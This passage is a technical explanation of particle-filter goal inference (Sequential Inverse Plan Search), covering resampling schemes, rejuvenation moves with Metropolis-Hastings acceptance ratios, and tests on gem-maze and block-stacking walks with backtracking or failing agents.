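The block-stacking task has five goals, so the filter uses fifty particles and a threshold of 12.5. If all ten particles for one goal match and the other forty don't, the effective sample size is again about 10, but this time that is below the threshold, so the filter resamples. With ten particles per goal, a threshold of one quarter prevents this resampling and keeps the losing goals' particles only when there are at most four goals and most of the leading goal's plans fit. If only seven of the ten yellow plans match in the gem maze, the filter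 resamples there too.

### Copies share a past and the rest of a plan

Resampling copies a whole particle, including its history and any steps left in its plan. The nine yellow particles in the example descend from two originals, so until their plans run out they represent at most two guesses about the person's route. If five of them have "up, up" left and the person goes right, all five are in the wrong place. The copies start to differ only when each one runs its own search.

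Jacob and colleagues studied shared ancestry because it determines how much memory a filter needs to store its particles' histories. The histories of the surviving particles merge as they are traced backwards, until they reach a single common ancestor. They proved that under multinomial resampling, the method of independent draws used above, the expected number of steps back to this ancestor is at most a constant times N log N, however long the filter has been running. A filter that has run for T steps can therefore store all the surviving histories in about T + C N log N places, for some constant C, instead of the T × N needed to keep every particle.

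The proof assumes that the filter resamples at every step and that the likelihood of an observation stays between two fixed positive limits. Jacob and colleagues call the second assumption very strong. In their simulations of a plankton population model, with up to 1,000 time steps, the size of the tree of surviving histories followed the predicted pattern. Stratified and systematic resampling, two less random methods described below, behaved similarly but with different constants.

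When each particle's goal is fixed, once all the particles descend from the same starting particle, they all have its goal and no particle has any other. Without rejuvenation, the result of Jacob and colleagues therefore also limits how long a filter that meets their conditions can consider more than one goal.

Resampling loses some particles by chance, regardless of the evidence. If thirty particles have equal weights and the filter draws thirty times with replacement, on average only about 19 of the originals are copied and the other 11 are lost. Systematic resampling would copy each particle exactly once here and lose none, as Jacob and colleagues point out. A simpler solution is to resample only when the effective sample size falls, because the filter then never resamples equally weighted particles.

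### Four ways to choose the copies

The published pseudocode for SIPS calls for resampling without specifying a method. The four standard methods all give the new particles equal weights and copy each old particle N × w times on average, where N is the number of particles and w is the old particle's weight. They differ in how far the actual number of copies can be from that average.

Multinomial resampling makes N independent draws. Residual resampling first gives each particle the whole-number part of N × w copies and draws only the remaining places at random. In the example, N × w is 4.5 for each yellow particle, so each gets four copies for certain, and two places remain. The leftover fractions add up to 2, and blue's four particles contribute 0.5, so each draw picks blue with probability 1/4. Blue disappears if neither draw picks it, which happens with probability (3/4)², or about 56%.

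Stratified resampling lays the weights end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into N equal intervals. It draws one random point in each interval and copies the particle whose segment contains that point. Systematic resampling uses the same position in every interval, so one random number determines the whole result. In the example, if the particles are in the order yellow, red, blue, the two yellow particles fill the first nine intervals and red and blue each fill half of the tenth, so blue disappears half the time under either method.

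| Method | Chance of losing blue in the example | What is certain to keep a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 60% | Nothing, unless it has all the weight |
| Residual | 56% | Any single particle with weight 1/N or more |
| Stratified | 50% | Any unbroken run of particles with total weight 2/N or more |
| Systematic | 50% | Any unbroken run of particles with total weight 1/N or more |

No resampling method that produces equal weights and the right average number of copies can keep Blue more than half the time, because Blue should get only half a copy on average. A goal with 2% of the weight should get an average of 0.6 copies among 30 particles, so every such method loses it at least 40% of the time. With 150 particles, the average rises to three copies, and the choice of method matters more. Systematic resampling gives the goal all three if its particles are next to each other in the list.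 Residual resampling doesn't guarantee it any copies if the 2% is spread evenly over ten particles, since each particle should get only 0.3 copies on average.

Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2005), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, proved that residual and stratified resampling never add more variance to an estimate than multinomial resampling does. Under stratified resampling, a particle's number of copies can differ from its average by more than one, although they write that the difference is always less than one. For example, a particle with weight 1.2/N gets 1.2 copies on average, but it may cover 0.6 of each of two adjacent intervals. The random points in those intervals then both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so it disappears 16% of the time.

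Systematic resampling has no general guarantee on variance, and a counterexample from Douc and colleagues, applied to goals, shows how it can eliminate a plausible one. Suppose thirty particles alternate in the list between two goals, blue and red, starting with blue, and blue has 25% of the total weight. Each blue particle takes up half an interval and each red one takes up one and a half, so every pair fills exactly two intervals. If the shared random position falls in the first half of the interval, all fifteen blue particles get a copy. If it falls in the second half, none do. Blue therefore disappears half the time despite having a quarter of the weight, while under multinomial resampling the chance would be about 1 in 5,600.

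Douc and colleagues think such cases are probably rare, and found that shuffling the list first removes the problem. But a program that assigns goals to its particles in rotation would produce this kind of list. Sorting the particles by goal also works, and would give blue seven or eight copies every time.

Systematic resampling is nevertheless the most widely used method, according to Doucet and Johansen, because it is easy to program and usually performs best. Its theory is less complete than that of residual or stratified resampling. A central limit theorem describes how the error shrinks as particles are added, and Douc and colleagues proved one for residual resampling. *Central limit theorem for the stratified resampling mechanism* (2023) covers the stratified method and cites a case where systematic resampling fails to converge in the usual strong sense.

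### Keeping weak goals at low weights

All four methods can lose a weak goal because they make the new weights equal. With ten particles, a goal can have a tenth of the weight or none, but not 5%. Methods that allow unequal weights avoid this restriction.

Fearnhead and Clifford (2003), in *On-line inference for hidden Markov models via particle filters*, introduced one for hidden quantities with a limited number of possible values. A filter of this kind can extend each particle in every possible way, which leaves it with more candidates than it has room for. To cut them down to M, it finds the number C for which

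min(1, C w₁) + min(1, C w₂) + … = M

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Every candidate with a weight of at least 1/C stays and keeps its exact weight. Each of the others survives with probability C w and, if it survives, gets the weight 1/C. Fearnhead and Clifford proved that no other unbiased method has a smaller squared error, which is the expected squared difference between the old weights and the new ones.

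Suppose the filter has to cut the ten particles in the example to five. Then C is 30 and the cutoff is about 0.033. The two yellow particles keep their weights of 0.45 each. Three of the other eight survive, each with a weight of about 0.033. If the filter picks these three by systematic resampling from a list sorted by goal, at least one is always blue. A method that gives all five survivors equal weights would lose every blue particle at least 75% of the time, because the expected number of blue copies would be only 0.25.

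A goal can still disappear under this method if its total weight is below the cutoff. One particle with a weight of 0.01 would survive only 30% of the time. The method is also a poor fit for SIPS as published. It saves space by never storing the same hypothesis twice, which works when a filter can list every continuation, as *Estimating Boltzmann Averages for Protein Structural Quantities Using Sequential Monte Carlo* (2022) explains in its review of the method. But a partial plan has far too many continuations to list. If there are as many places as particles, the method keeps every particle at its old weight, so it does nothing about the collapse.

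Another option is to resample the particles for each goal separately. *Resampling in conditional SMC algorithms* (Finke, Johansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of this called partitioned resampling, which divides the particles into blocks and resamples within each block. The paper shows that the method remains unbiased as long as the weights are adjusted to match. With one block for each gem, the blue particles would always share blue's 5% among themselves, and blue could not disappear. However, the filter has to keep at least one particle for every goal and continue planning for it. Particles within a block can also still share ancestry, so all the blue particles may end up as copies of one plan.

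### Why the effective sample size looks healthy

The warning from Elvira and colleagues is especially relevant here because resampling returns the effective sample size to its maximum even when a goal has just lost its last particle.

Finke and colleagues describe an extreme resampling method that picks a single particle in proportion to its weight and fills all N places with copies of it. The method is unbiased because each goal gets the right share of the particles on average over many runs. In any one run, however, only one goal remains, even though the effective sample size is N. They use this example to show that an unbiased method doesn't necessarily give better estimates as the number of particles grows.

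Counting the distinct goals still in the set would reveal an extinction, and counting distinct ancestors would reveal how many particles are copies. Neither count shows whether a missing goal was the right one. Another useful check is the average factor by which the latest observation multiplied the weights, before rescaling. Doucet and Johansen use this average, weighted by the particles' previous weights, to estimate how probable the new observation was given the earlier ones. In the ten-particle example, when the person turned towards the blue gem, the average would fall to about 1/3,000 of its value for a perfect match, while the effective sample size would stay at 10. Such a drop can also mean that the right goal is still present but all its plans are wrong.

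## Bringing back discarded goals and repairing plans

Rejuvenation can restore a goal that no particle holds. It proposes a random change to a particle's goal or plan, then accepts or rejects the change using a rule that preserves the goal posterior.

The idea comes from statistics. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods explore a complicated distribution by making a long series of random changes to a sample. In *Following a moving target*, Gilks and Berzuini (2001) considered this too slow when every new observation changes the distribution. Particle filters are faster but degenerate over time. Gilks and Berzuini's method, resample-move, combines the two. The filter resamples as usual, then applies MCMC changes to each particle so that identical copies become different.

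An MCMC run normally starts from an arbitrary point and discards its early samples as burn-in. Marques and Storvik (2013), in *Particle move-reweighting strategies for online inference*, explain that resample-move doesn't need burn-in because the particles already follow the target distribution when the changes begin. For the same reason, the user can choose how many changes to apply to each particle. Nicolas Chopin (2002) used a similar filter for static models, in which the unknown quantity, like a fixed goal, never changes while evidence about it accumulates.

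### The acceptance rule

The usual rule is called Metropolis-Hastings. Let z be everything a particle contains, π(z) its probability under the target distribution, and q(z′ | z) the probability of proposing z′ when the particle is at z. The filter computes

α = [π(z′) × q(z | z′)] / [π(z) × q(z′ | z)]

and accepts the change with probability α, or always if α is 1 or more. If it rejects the change, the particle stays as it was. The π terms favour hypotheses that are more probable, and the q terms correct for a proposal that suggests some hypotheses more often than others.

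Suppose red is three times as probable as yellow, and a filter has 600 red particles and 200 yellow ones. Half the particles in each group propose switching to the other goal. For a switch from red to yellow, α is 1/3, so about 100 of the 300 proposals succeed. All 100 proposals to switch from yellow to red succeed, so the totals stay at about 600 and 200. The rule preserves the target distribution because, for every pair of hypotheses, it makes the expected number of switches equal in both directions.

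Rejuvenation preserves a correct distribution more easily than it restores one. If all 800 particles had started as red, one round would have left about 667 red and 133 yellow, a ratio of five to one, and a second would have lowered the ratio to 3.5 to one. The argument for skipping burn-in therefore doesn't hold once a goal has lost all its particles, and a single round of rejuvenation may bring back too few particles for that goal.

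### Proposing a different goal

Sequential Inverse Plan Search picks one of two kinds of rejuvenation move at random for each particle. The goal move proposes a new goal g′ from a distribution Q, which gives higher probability to goals at a smaller heuristic distance from the person's last observed position. It then simulates a person with that goal from the beginning, which gives a new history x′ of plans, actions and states.

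The target probability of a goal g with history x is proportional to P(g) × P(x | g) × P(o | x), where o stands for all the observations so far. The probability of proposing g′ and x′ is Q(g′) × P(x′ | g′). Putting these into the general formula gives

α = [P(g′) P(x′ | g′) P(o | x′) × Q(g) P(x | g)] / [P(g) P(x | g) P(o | x) × Q(g′) P(x′ | g′)]

The model's probability for each history appears once above the line and once below it, so both cancel:

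α = [P(g′) / P(g)] × [Q(g) / Q(g′)] × [P(o | x′) / P(o | x)]

The filter therefore compares only the priors, the proposal probabilities and how well each history fits the observations, without having to compute how likely the planner was to produce a particular plan.

In the small maze with the key at (2,1), suppose the person steps from (1,1) to (2,1) and picks up the key, while a red particle has moved to (3,1) without it. The particle is one square off and has one wrong fact, so its likelihood is about 57,000 times lower than that of a perfect match. The filter proposes the blue gem for this particle, and the new simulated person also picks up the key.

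From (2,1), the blue gem is 4 squares away by rows and columns, and the other two are 5 away. If Q is proportional to exp(−distance), it proposes blue with probability 0.58 and each of the others with probability 0.21. With equal priors,

α = 1 × (0.21 / 0.58) × 57,000 ≈ 21,000

so the filter accepts the change. If a blue particle that matched the person received the opposite proposal, α would be about 1/21,000 and the change would almost certainly fail. Under the usual noise settings, few decisions are close, because one square's error changes α by a factor of 3,000.

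The pseudocode published by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leaves out the prior ratio, P(g′) / P(g), from the derived formula. This made no difference in their accuracy tests, where every goal had the same prior. But suppose the priors are 0.6 for red and 0.2 for yellow, both goals fit the observations equally well, and Q treats them equally. Without the prior ratio, the filter would accept every switch in either direction, and repeated moves would make the goals equally common.

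The pseudocode also sets Q to a softmax of the distances, which would favour the farthest goal. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so the pseudocode is probably missing a minus sign. Without it, the rule would still preserve the target distribution, because α corrects for any Q that gives every goal nonzero probability, but most proposals would be wasted.

The pseudocode rejuvenates a particle before extending it to the newest observation, yet it lists that observation among the inputs. If the acceptance ratio α included it, the weight update later in the loop would count it a second time. α should therefore cover only the observations that the particle has already reached.

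### Replanning from where the paths part

The second move keeps the goal and repairs the plan. It picks a time t* close to where the simulated path departs from the observed one, keeps everything before t*, and proposes a new sequence of plans from there on. Here the acceptance ratio has four parts:

α = [P(new | past, g) / P(old | past, g)] × [Q(old) / Q(new)] × [Q(t* | x′) / Q(t* | x)] × [P(o | x′) / P(o | x)]

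"Old" and "new" are the two versions of the history from t* onwards, and "past" is the history they share before t*. The goal's prior cancels because the goal hasn't changed. The probability of the shared past and the likelihood of the observations before t* also cancel.

Suppose a person starts at (1,1) on an open floor and wants a gem at (4,4). The person goes right, up and right. A particle with the correct goal goes right, right and up, so it is in the wrong place only at the third of the four observations, when it is at (3,1) and the person is at (2,2). This mismatch lowers the particle's likelihood by a factor of about 9 million. The filter replans from (2,1), and the new plan begins "up, right", as the person's route does from there.

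If the proposal runs the model's own planner, the first two ratios cancel. The third depends on how the filter picks t*. Suppose it picks the point of departure with probability 0.7 and each of the other three times with probability 0.1, but picks each of the four times with probability 0.25 when a path matches throughout. The third ratio is then 0.25 / 0.7, or about 0.36, which makes α about 3 million.

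The third ratio can cause trouble if the rule for picking t* is too strict. If the filter always picked the exact point of departure or, if there was none, the latest time, it would pick the latest time after a perfect repair and could never pick the original t*. Q(t* | x′) would then be zero, so α would be zero and the filter would reject every perfect repair. Giving every time some probability avoids this.

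The printed pseudocode leaves out the first of the four ratios, which compares how likely the model is to produce each plan. Suppose the planner produces the old plan with probability 0.6 and the new one with probability 0.2, and both fit the observations equally well. If the proposal is the planner and the time ratio is 1, the correct α is 1 in both directions. The printed formula gives 3 for the switch to the new plan and 1/3 for the switch back. Repeated moves would make the two plans equally common, although the old plan should be three times as common as the new one.

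If the proposal instead copies the observed route, leaving out this ratio would let a particle adopt that route even when someone with the particle's goal would rarely plan it. The mistake may be only in the paper's text, since Gen computed the acceptance ratios in the program itself.

### Long histories make a new goal harder to accept

The replanning move can keep the part of a history that already fits. The goal move has to simulate the whole history again, because the goal affects every plan since the first step. The new history has to match the person's entire route, including any detours and arbitrary choices between equally good paths.

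*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) explains that if a program draws all its random choices from the prior before comparing the result with the data, the share of good draws falls exponentially with the number of choices. Sequential Monte Carlo avoids this by making and checking a few choices at a time. The goal move again draws a whole history at once, so the problem returns.

Suppose a simulated person with the right goal matches each of the real person's steps with probability 0.8. The chance of matching the whole route is 33% after 5 steps, 1.2% after 20 and about 1 in 70,000 after 50. With 90 particles, a one-in-four chance of a goal move and the 0.58 probability of proposing blue given above, each round of rejuvenation produces about 13 blue proposals. On average, about four of them match the whole route after 5 steps. After 20 steps, there is only a 14% chance that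 at least one matches.

A new history only has to match the observations about as well as the one it replaces. Suppose a yellow particle matches the first 18 observations, then is off by one square at the next and two at the one after. These errors multiply its likelihood by e⁻⁴⁰. A new blue history that is one square off at five of the 20 observations fits equally well. If it were one square off at six, and the priors and Q were equal, the filter would accept it only about once in 3,000 tries.

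If the yellow particle is three squares off at the next observation, the blue history can include up to 14 such errors instead of five. A discarded goal may therefore be easier to restore after the person has walked well away from the other goals.

The later version of the filter, which stores a policy and scores the observed actions, avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't need to simulate a matching route for the new goal by chance. In the small maze, the steps to (3,2) had a combined probability of about 0.53 for yellow and 0.07 for red. If the priors and proposals were equal, a proposal to switch from red to yellow would have an α of about 7. The filter still has to plan for the new goal at every past step, which takes longer as the history grows.

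### What the moves cost

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that the filter needed rejuvenation to handle highly suboptimal and failed plans. To demonstrate this, they used 30 particles per goal, or 90 in the gem maze, and chose the goal move with probability 0.25. In their quantitative tests, they used 10 particles per goal and left out rejuvenation because it was hard to tune and could increase the running time.

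Their accuracy figures therefore don't show how much the moves help. The demonstrations also don't separate the effect of rejuvenation from the effect of having three times as many particles. A run of the same difficult routes with 90 particles and no moves would have been useful.

By a rough estimate, a round of rejuvenation after 20 steps expands almost nine times as many states as an ordinary step. Suppose plans last five steps on average and each search expands 38 states. In an ordinary step, about 18 of the 90 particles need a search, or about 680 expansions. A round of rejuvenation makes about 22 goal proposals, and each needs four searches to simulate the whole 20-step history, for a total of about 3,400 expansions. The other particles receive a replanning move, which adds about 2,600 expansions if each needs one search. After 100 steps, the goal proposals alone would take about 17,000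 expansions.

Marques and Storvik give the general computation time of resample-move as O(tNM) at time t, where N is the number of particles and M is the number of MCMC changes to each. A filter that rejuvenates at every step therefore takes total time proportional to the square of the episode's length. If the moves change only the last s steps, the computation time at each step falls to O(sNM). SIPS's goal move can't work within such a window, but replanning moves can, because the earlier history cancels out of α.

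Memory also becomes a concern, because the filter has to keep all the observations and enough of each particle's history to score it again. Goal moves reduce the memory saving that Jacob and colleagues found from shared ancestry, because a particle with a rewritten history no longer shares any of that history with the others.

The tuning problem comes from the proposals. If Q is proportional to exp(−distance), a gem is proposed once for every 22,000 proposals of a gem 10 squares nearer. This works poorly when someone walks away from a gem to fetch a key. A flatter Q would propose the distant gem more often, but would also run more searches for goals that don't fit. *A forward-only scheme for online learning of proposal distributions in particle filters* (2026) notes that building good proposals by hand requires a deep understanding of the target distribution, and that reducing this manual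 work is still an active area of research.

### Proposals written as programs

Lew, Matheos and colleagues (2023), in *SMCP3*, introduced a more flexible way to revise particles. The name stands for sequential Monte Carlo with probabilistic program proposals. The user writes two programs that make random choices. The forward program looks at an old particle and the new observation, and proposes a revised particle. The backward program looks at the revised particle and guesses what the old one was. In the simplest case, the filter updates the weight by

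new weight = old weight × [P(z′, all observations) × B(z | z′)] / [P(z, earlier observations) × F(z′ | z)]

where F and B are the probabilities of the forward and backward programs' choices. The programs can also make intermediate random choices that don't appear in the particle, such as the choices made during a search. Lew and colleagues' implementation in Gen derives the weight automatically, so the user doesn't have to work out by hand which terms cancel.

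An example in the documentation for probcomp's *GenSMCP3.jl* (2023) estimates a fixed hidden number from a series of noisy measurements. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. After measurements of 1, 2 and 3, the best estimate is about 2, but in an ordinary filter with 1,000 particles, only about eight would have started within 1 of that value. The forward program draws a new value for every particle near the average of all the measurements so far. The backward program draws the old value near the average of the measurements before the latest one. When a fourth measurement of 10 arrives, the particles can move to around 4, even if none was there before.

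A goal is also a fixed hidden quantity, so the same approach could allow each particle's goal to change after every observation. A forward program might detect that the person has picked up a key, propose the blue gem as the goal and build a plan that includes the key. Lew and colleagues demonstrated the method on 3D object tracking, state-space models and data clustering, but not on goal inference. In the applications they tested, it could improve the samples and estimates with less computation.

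SMCP3 has no accept-or-reject step. It always replaces the old particle with the revised one and adjusts the weight to account for the difference. Marques and Storvik proposed a similar option for MCMC moves, and GenParticleFilters.jl's *Particle Rejuvenation* documents both kinds of move. If the red particle from the key example switched to blue under a reweighting move that used the same proposals, its weight would be multiplied by 21,000. If a good blue particle switched to red, its weight would be divided by 21,000, whereas Metropolis-Hastings would almost certainly have rejected the switch. A careless reweighting move can therefore replace good hypotheses with bad ones and cause the weight collapse that rejuvenation is supposed to relieve.

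The backward program affects how uneven the weights become. The GenParticleFilters.jl documentation recommends making it approximate the distribution of old particles that could have led to the revised one. If almost every particle had the yellow gem as its goal before the revision, the backward program should usually propose yellow, even when the revised particle's goal is blue.

### When to rejuvenate, and what to forget

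SIPS rejuvenates particles only after resampling, which is a bad time to recover goals that no particle holds any more. In the ten-particle example, the filter lost the blue gem as a goal just after the person had been walking towards the yellow one, so a proposal that favours nearby goals would probably have produced yellow. When the person later turned towards blue, the effective sample size stayed at 10, so rejuvenation would not have run again.

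Marques and Storvik show that the filter can make MCMC moves before resampling and that the weights stay valid without adjustment. A better trigger than resampling for bringing back a missing goal would be a sharp fall in the average factor by which a new observation multiplies the weights.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses a trigger of this kind for a different task, tracking the hidden state of an environment. Its method rejuvenates the particles when their total weight after an observation falls below K, the intended number of particles. It then draws new starting states, replays the recorded actions from each one and keeps the results with probability proportional to how well they fit the observations so far. Because the actions are recorded, the method doesn't have to guess them for new particles, but it still has to replay the whole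 history.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* describes a filter that proposes new goals at every step from partly spelled words. Rejuvenation gives the algorithm a running time of O(T²) for T steps, although reusing earlier likelihood calculations brings it closer to O(T) in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention a variant that forgets earlier observations, which would guarantee O(T).

Forgetting earlier observations changes the posterior. In the two-step calculation at the start, red, yellow and blue ended with probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. If the observer keeps only the second step, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17. Red loses its lead because all the evidence for it over yellow came from the first step. GenParticleFilters.jl's *Particle Updating* similarly warns that an update must not discard earlier observations if the result is supposed to take them into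 account.

A filter that forgets also has to score old and new particles on the same observations. If it scores a new blue particle on only the last five observations while the yellow particles still carry penalties from the first fifteen, blue has an unfair advantage. Forgetting makes more sense when the person may have changed goals, because the early steps may then be evidence about a goal the person has given up. The model that best matched Baker and colleagues' participants allows for such changes.

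## Agents that backtrack, fail or slip

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on walks through the gem maze that they designed to include mistakes by the agent, and compared it with two other methods. They ran SIPS with rejuvenation and 30 particles per gem. The second method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, scores each action with the Boltzmann formula and a table of values. The third was the simpler variant of plan recognition as planning, which compares the length of a route with that of the best route overall.

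Value iteration over the whole maze didn't converge, and it left the Boltzmann observer with equal probabilities for the three gems throughout. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore gave this observer the test walks in advance and had it compute values only for the states in them. An online observer can't see the walks in advance, so this gives the baseline an advantage in the comparison.

### Turning back for a second key

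In the first walk, the agent wants the blue gem and needs two keys to get it. It picks up one key, walks past the other, and unlocks a door, then turns back at about step 17 for the key it skipped.

SIPS favours no goal at first. It favours the yellow gem once the agent takes the first key, which an agent seeking the red gem wouldn't need. The probability of yellow rises further when the agent ignores the second key and opens the door, and SIPS switches to blue once the agent turns back. The Boltzmann observer's estimates change in a similar way but much more gradually, and it still gives yellow a high probability after the agent has turned around. Plan recognition gives yellow too high a probability and is slow to correct it.

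Suppose, for example, that an agent in a corridor has walked 7 squares past the second key when it turns. The yellow gem is 10 steps ahead, and the blue gem is 20 steps away by way of the key.

The Boltzmann observer used α = 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, so an action that leads to the gem in d steps has a value of 0.9 to the power d − 1. For an agent seeking the yellow gem, stepping forward has a value of 0.39 and stepping back has a value of 0.31, since a step back adds two steps to the trip. The formula then gives a step back a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for an agent seeking the blue gem. One step back therefore multiplies the odds of blue over yellow by only 1.3. It is weak evidence because an agent that makes random slips could easily undo its own last step.

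In plan recognition, the seven squares past the key count against blue twice, because the agent has to walk them again. This makes the best remaining route to blue 14 steps longer than the best route at the start, which divides blue's likelihood by about 1.2 million when β = 1. Each step back adds two steps to yellow's route, which multiplies blue's odds by 7.4. Blue becomes as likely as yellow only after seven steps back, when the agent is at the key again. In the actual run, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that the slow recovery lasted from step 17 to step 24.

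In SIPS, a yellow particle's plan leads forwards, so when the agent takes a single step back, the two are two squares apart and the particle's weight is divided by e³², or about 8 × 10¹³. Some blue particles reproduce the agent's mistake. Their first plan leaves out the second key, and when it runs out, a new search produces a plan that goes back. If the filter still has such particles, or rejuvenation can produce them, they now hold nearly all the weight.

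Because of discounting, the Boltzmann observer also favoured the red gem during the first eight steps, when the agent had given no sign of wanting it. Suppose one step leads equally directly towards a gem 5 steps away and a gem 20 steps away. If the agent can only move forward or backward, the formula gives that step a probability of 0.65 if the agent wants the near gem and 0.53 if it wants the far one, because the value of a distant gem hardly changes from one square to the next. The observer therefore treats the agent as more careless about distant goals and counts each efficient step as evidence for the nearest gem.

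A second backtracking walk gave similar results. The Boltzmann observer still favoured yellow while the agent was walking to the second key. Plan recognition had reduced the probability of blue so far that even red ranked higher for a few steps. SIPS switched to blue at step 20, as soon as the agent turned back.

### Using up the only key

The agent in another walk also wants the blue gem. It has one key and should collect two more from the bottom of the maze. Instead, it heads for the first door on the way to the gem and uses its key on it. It can't open the next door or go back for anything useful, and all three gems are now out of reach.

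| Turning point | SIPS | Boltzmann observer | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks past the door to the red gem | Drops red | Red falls slightly but still leads | Drops red |
| Step 19: agent turns towards blue's first door | Blue leads | Red leads | Blue does not rise |
| Step 21: agent spends its only key on that door | Blue still leads | Red leads, and the probabilities stop changing | All three equally likely |

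Both baselines score an action by how it affects the rest of the trip to the goal, but after step 21 the agent can no longer reach any gem. The Boltzmann observer's table then gives every action a value of zero for every gem, so each available action has the same probability whatever the agent's goal. The likelihoods cancel, and the posterior stays as it was at step 21, when it favoured red mostly because of the bias towards near goals.

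Plan recognition needs the length of a complete route to each gem through the agent's current position. If there is no such route to a gem, the length is infinite and the likelihood exp(−β × extra length) is zero. When this happens for all three gems, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the program assigns them equal probabilities. Red then regains the probability it had already lost.

The breakdown is worse when one goal stays reachable. In another failed walk, the agent's mistake left only the yellow gem reachable. The true goal then had a likelihood of zero, and plan recognition inferred that the agent wanted yellow. The Boltzmann observer inferred red. SIPS had converged on blue shortly before the agent got stuck.

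A fixed penalty for unreachable goals would avoid the zeros but wouldn't fix the inference. In the first failed walk, all three gems would get the same penalty, so the agent's approach to the blue gem's door still wouldn't count as evidence for blue. That approach is evidence because the route looked good to the agent when it planned it.

SIPS can use this evidence because its simulated agent searches only briefly, with a heuristic that ignores doors, so it may waste the key too. A blue particle then gets stuck in the same place as the agent and keeps matching the observations. The result depends on the heuristic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used distance through the maze, ignoring doors, for this walk and a count of rows and columns for the other three.

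The later policy version of the filter could have the same problem as the baselines. If its search is large enough to discover that spending the key leaves the gem unreachable, the estimated cost of that action is infinite, and the Boltzmann rule, taken literally, gives this mistake zero probability.

### How people judged the same walks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked people to guess the agent's goal. The participants watched ten walks, four optimal and six with a notable detour or failure. They picked the most likely gem at the start, at every sixth step and at the end, and each time used sliders to rate how likely the other two were relative to it.

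Across all ten walks, the average human judgement correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer. On the first backtracking walk, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The participants also leaned towards yellow at first and changed their minds when the agent turned around.

This pilot study had eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement, so its averages are rough either way. The walks were also hand-crafted. One reviewer of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found them unconvincing and wanted walks generated by a model of an agent that makes such mistakes. The complaint about circular evaluation was almost the opposite, since it concerned the walks that did come from such a model. Walks by real people who make mistakes would have addressed both complaints.

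A high correlation means that SIPS and the participants make similar assumptions about agents' mistakes, not that the inferences are right. That matters for a theory of how people infer one another's goals, but an observer that copies human judgement will share its errors.

### Mistaken goals, mistaken plans and slips

SIPS as published in 2020 allows for only one kind of error, a bad plan. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Alanqary, Lin and colleagues added two more. Their agent can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, and it can slip while carrying out a plan.

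The goal error suits tasks such as spelling a word with lettered blocks. At each step, with a small probability ε_g, the agent's current goal switches from the right word to a scrambled version, such as "cwoer" for "cower", or from a scrambled version back to the right word. The observer tries to infer the original word, whatever the agent's current goal is.

Because the same probability, ε_g, governs both changes, a confusion oddly lasts as long on average as a spell of clarity, which is 20 steps when ε_g is 0.05. The agent is confused with probability 0.33 after ten steps, and about half the time in the long run. The agent reads its goal only when it makes a new plan, so a confusion that begins and ends while it is still following an old plan does not affect its actions.

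Alanqary and colleagues kept the limited, noisy search from SIPS to model plan errors. They modeled slips with an agent that usually takes the planned action but, with probability ε_a, takes a random other available action. A slip often leaves the agent in a state that its plan doesn't cover, so it has to plan again.

One of their examples shows how an observer can tell a slip from a bad plan. Someone who takes a single step out of the house and then turns back for the keys has probably slipped, while someone who gets as far as the bus stop probably forgot the keys when planning. Suppose a person makes a plan without the keys 1% of the time, and takes any particular wrong step by accident 2% of the time. A slip is then twice as likely as a bad plan to explain one wrong step. Two accidental wrong steps in a row have a probability of 0.04%, so a bad plan is 25 times as likely to explain them.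 Longer detours favour a bad plan even more, since one bad plan can explain the whole detour but accidents would require a separate slip for every step.

Alanqary and colleagues tested the model against human judgements in two experiments, each with 16 designed action sequences. The gem maze experiment had four kinds of sequence: optimal routes, irreversible failures, a few false steps that the agent corrects, and short-sighted plans that force it to backtrack. They recruited 20 people online, paid them more for giving the true goal a higher probability, and analysed data from 18. Gems are too simple to confuse, so the model for this experiment included only plan errors and slips. The block-stacking experiment added misspelt words and used data from 27 people, who chose from five words and could select several if they seemed equally likely.

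The comparison models were a Boltzmann model and versions of the full model that each left out one kind of error. The full model had the highest overall correlation with human judgements, 0.88 in the maze and 0.89 in the block task.

The individual cases are more informative than the totals. In one maze sequence, the agent wants the red gem and wastes a key at step 8 on the first of the doors blocking it. Both the participants and the full model recognised the goal at that moment, although the participants could see that the agent would never reach it. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem still obtainable without a key.

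In a block sequence, the agent stacks "cwoer", then corrects it to "cower". People identified the word at step 9, when the tower had all five letters but in the wrong order, and stayed confident during the correction at step 17. The full model's inferences matched theirs. The Boltzmann model gave "cower" and "power" equal probability until the last block was in place.

The full model didn't always do best. When the maze agent's only errors were false steps, models with action noise alone did slightly better, though they did much worse on mistaken plans. In the block task, the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that these mistakes were too brief to look like plans, since the agent had to undo only one or two actions. The model without slips did worst throughout that experiment.

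They also fitted every model's parameters separately to each sequence, choosing the values that gave the highest correlation with the human answers. They justify this by assuming that people adjust their view of each individual to explain what that individual does. But an observer in the middle of a new episode has no human answers to fit. The correlations therefore show how closely each model can match people once it has been fitted to their answers, and a model with more kinds of error has more freedom to match them. The comparison is fairer where a model fails even with its best settings, as the Boltzmann model does with "cwoer".

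### Wrong settings for the planner

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested mismatched agents by changing one setting of the agents' planner at a time, while keeping the filter at its usual r = 2, q = 0.95 and γ = 0.1. The scores are again the share of problems in which the filter ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point.

| The agents' planner | Average search budget | Gem maze | Block stacking |
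|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the filter's | 38 | 73% | 87% |
| r = 1 | 19 | 60% | 90% |
| r = 4 | 76 | 73% | 90% |
| q = 0.9 | 18 | 60% | 83% |
| γ = 0.5 (noisier search) | 38 | 67% | 83% |
| γ = 0.02 (less noisy search) | 38 | 77% | 87% |

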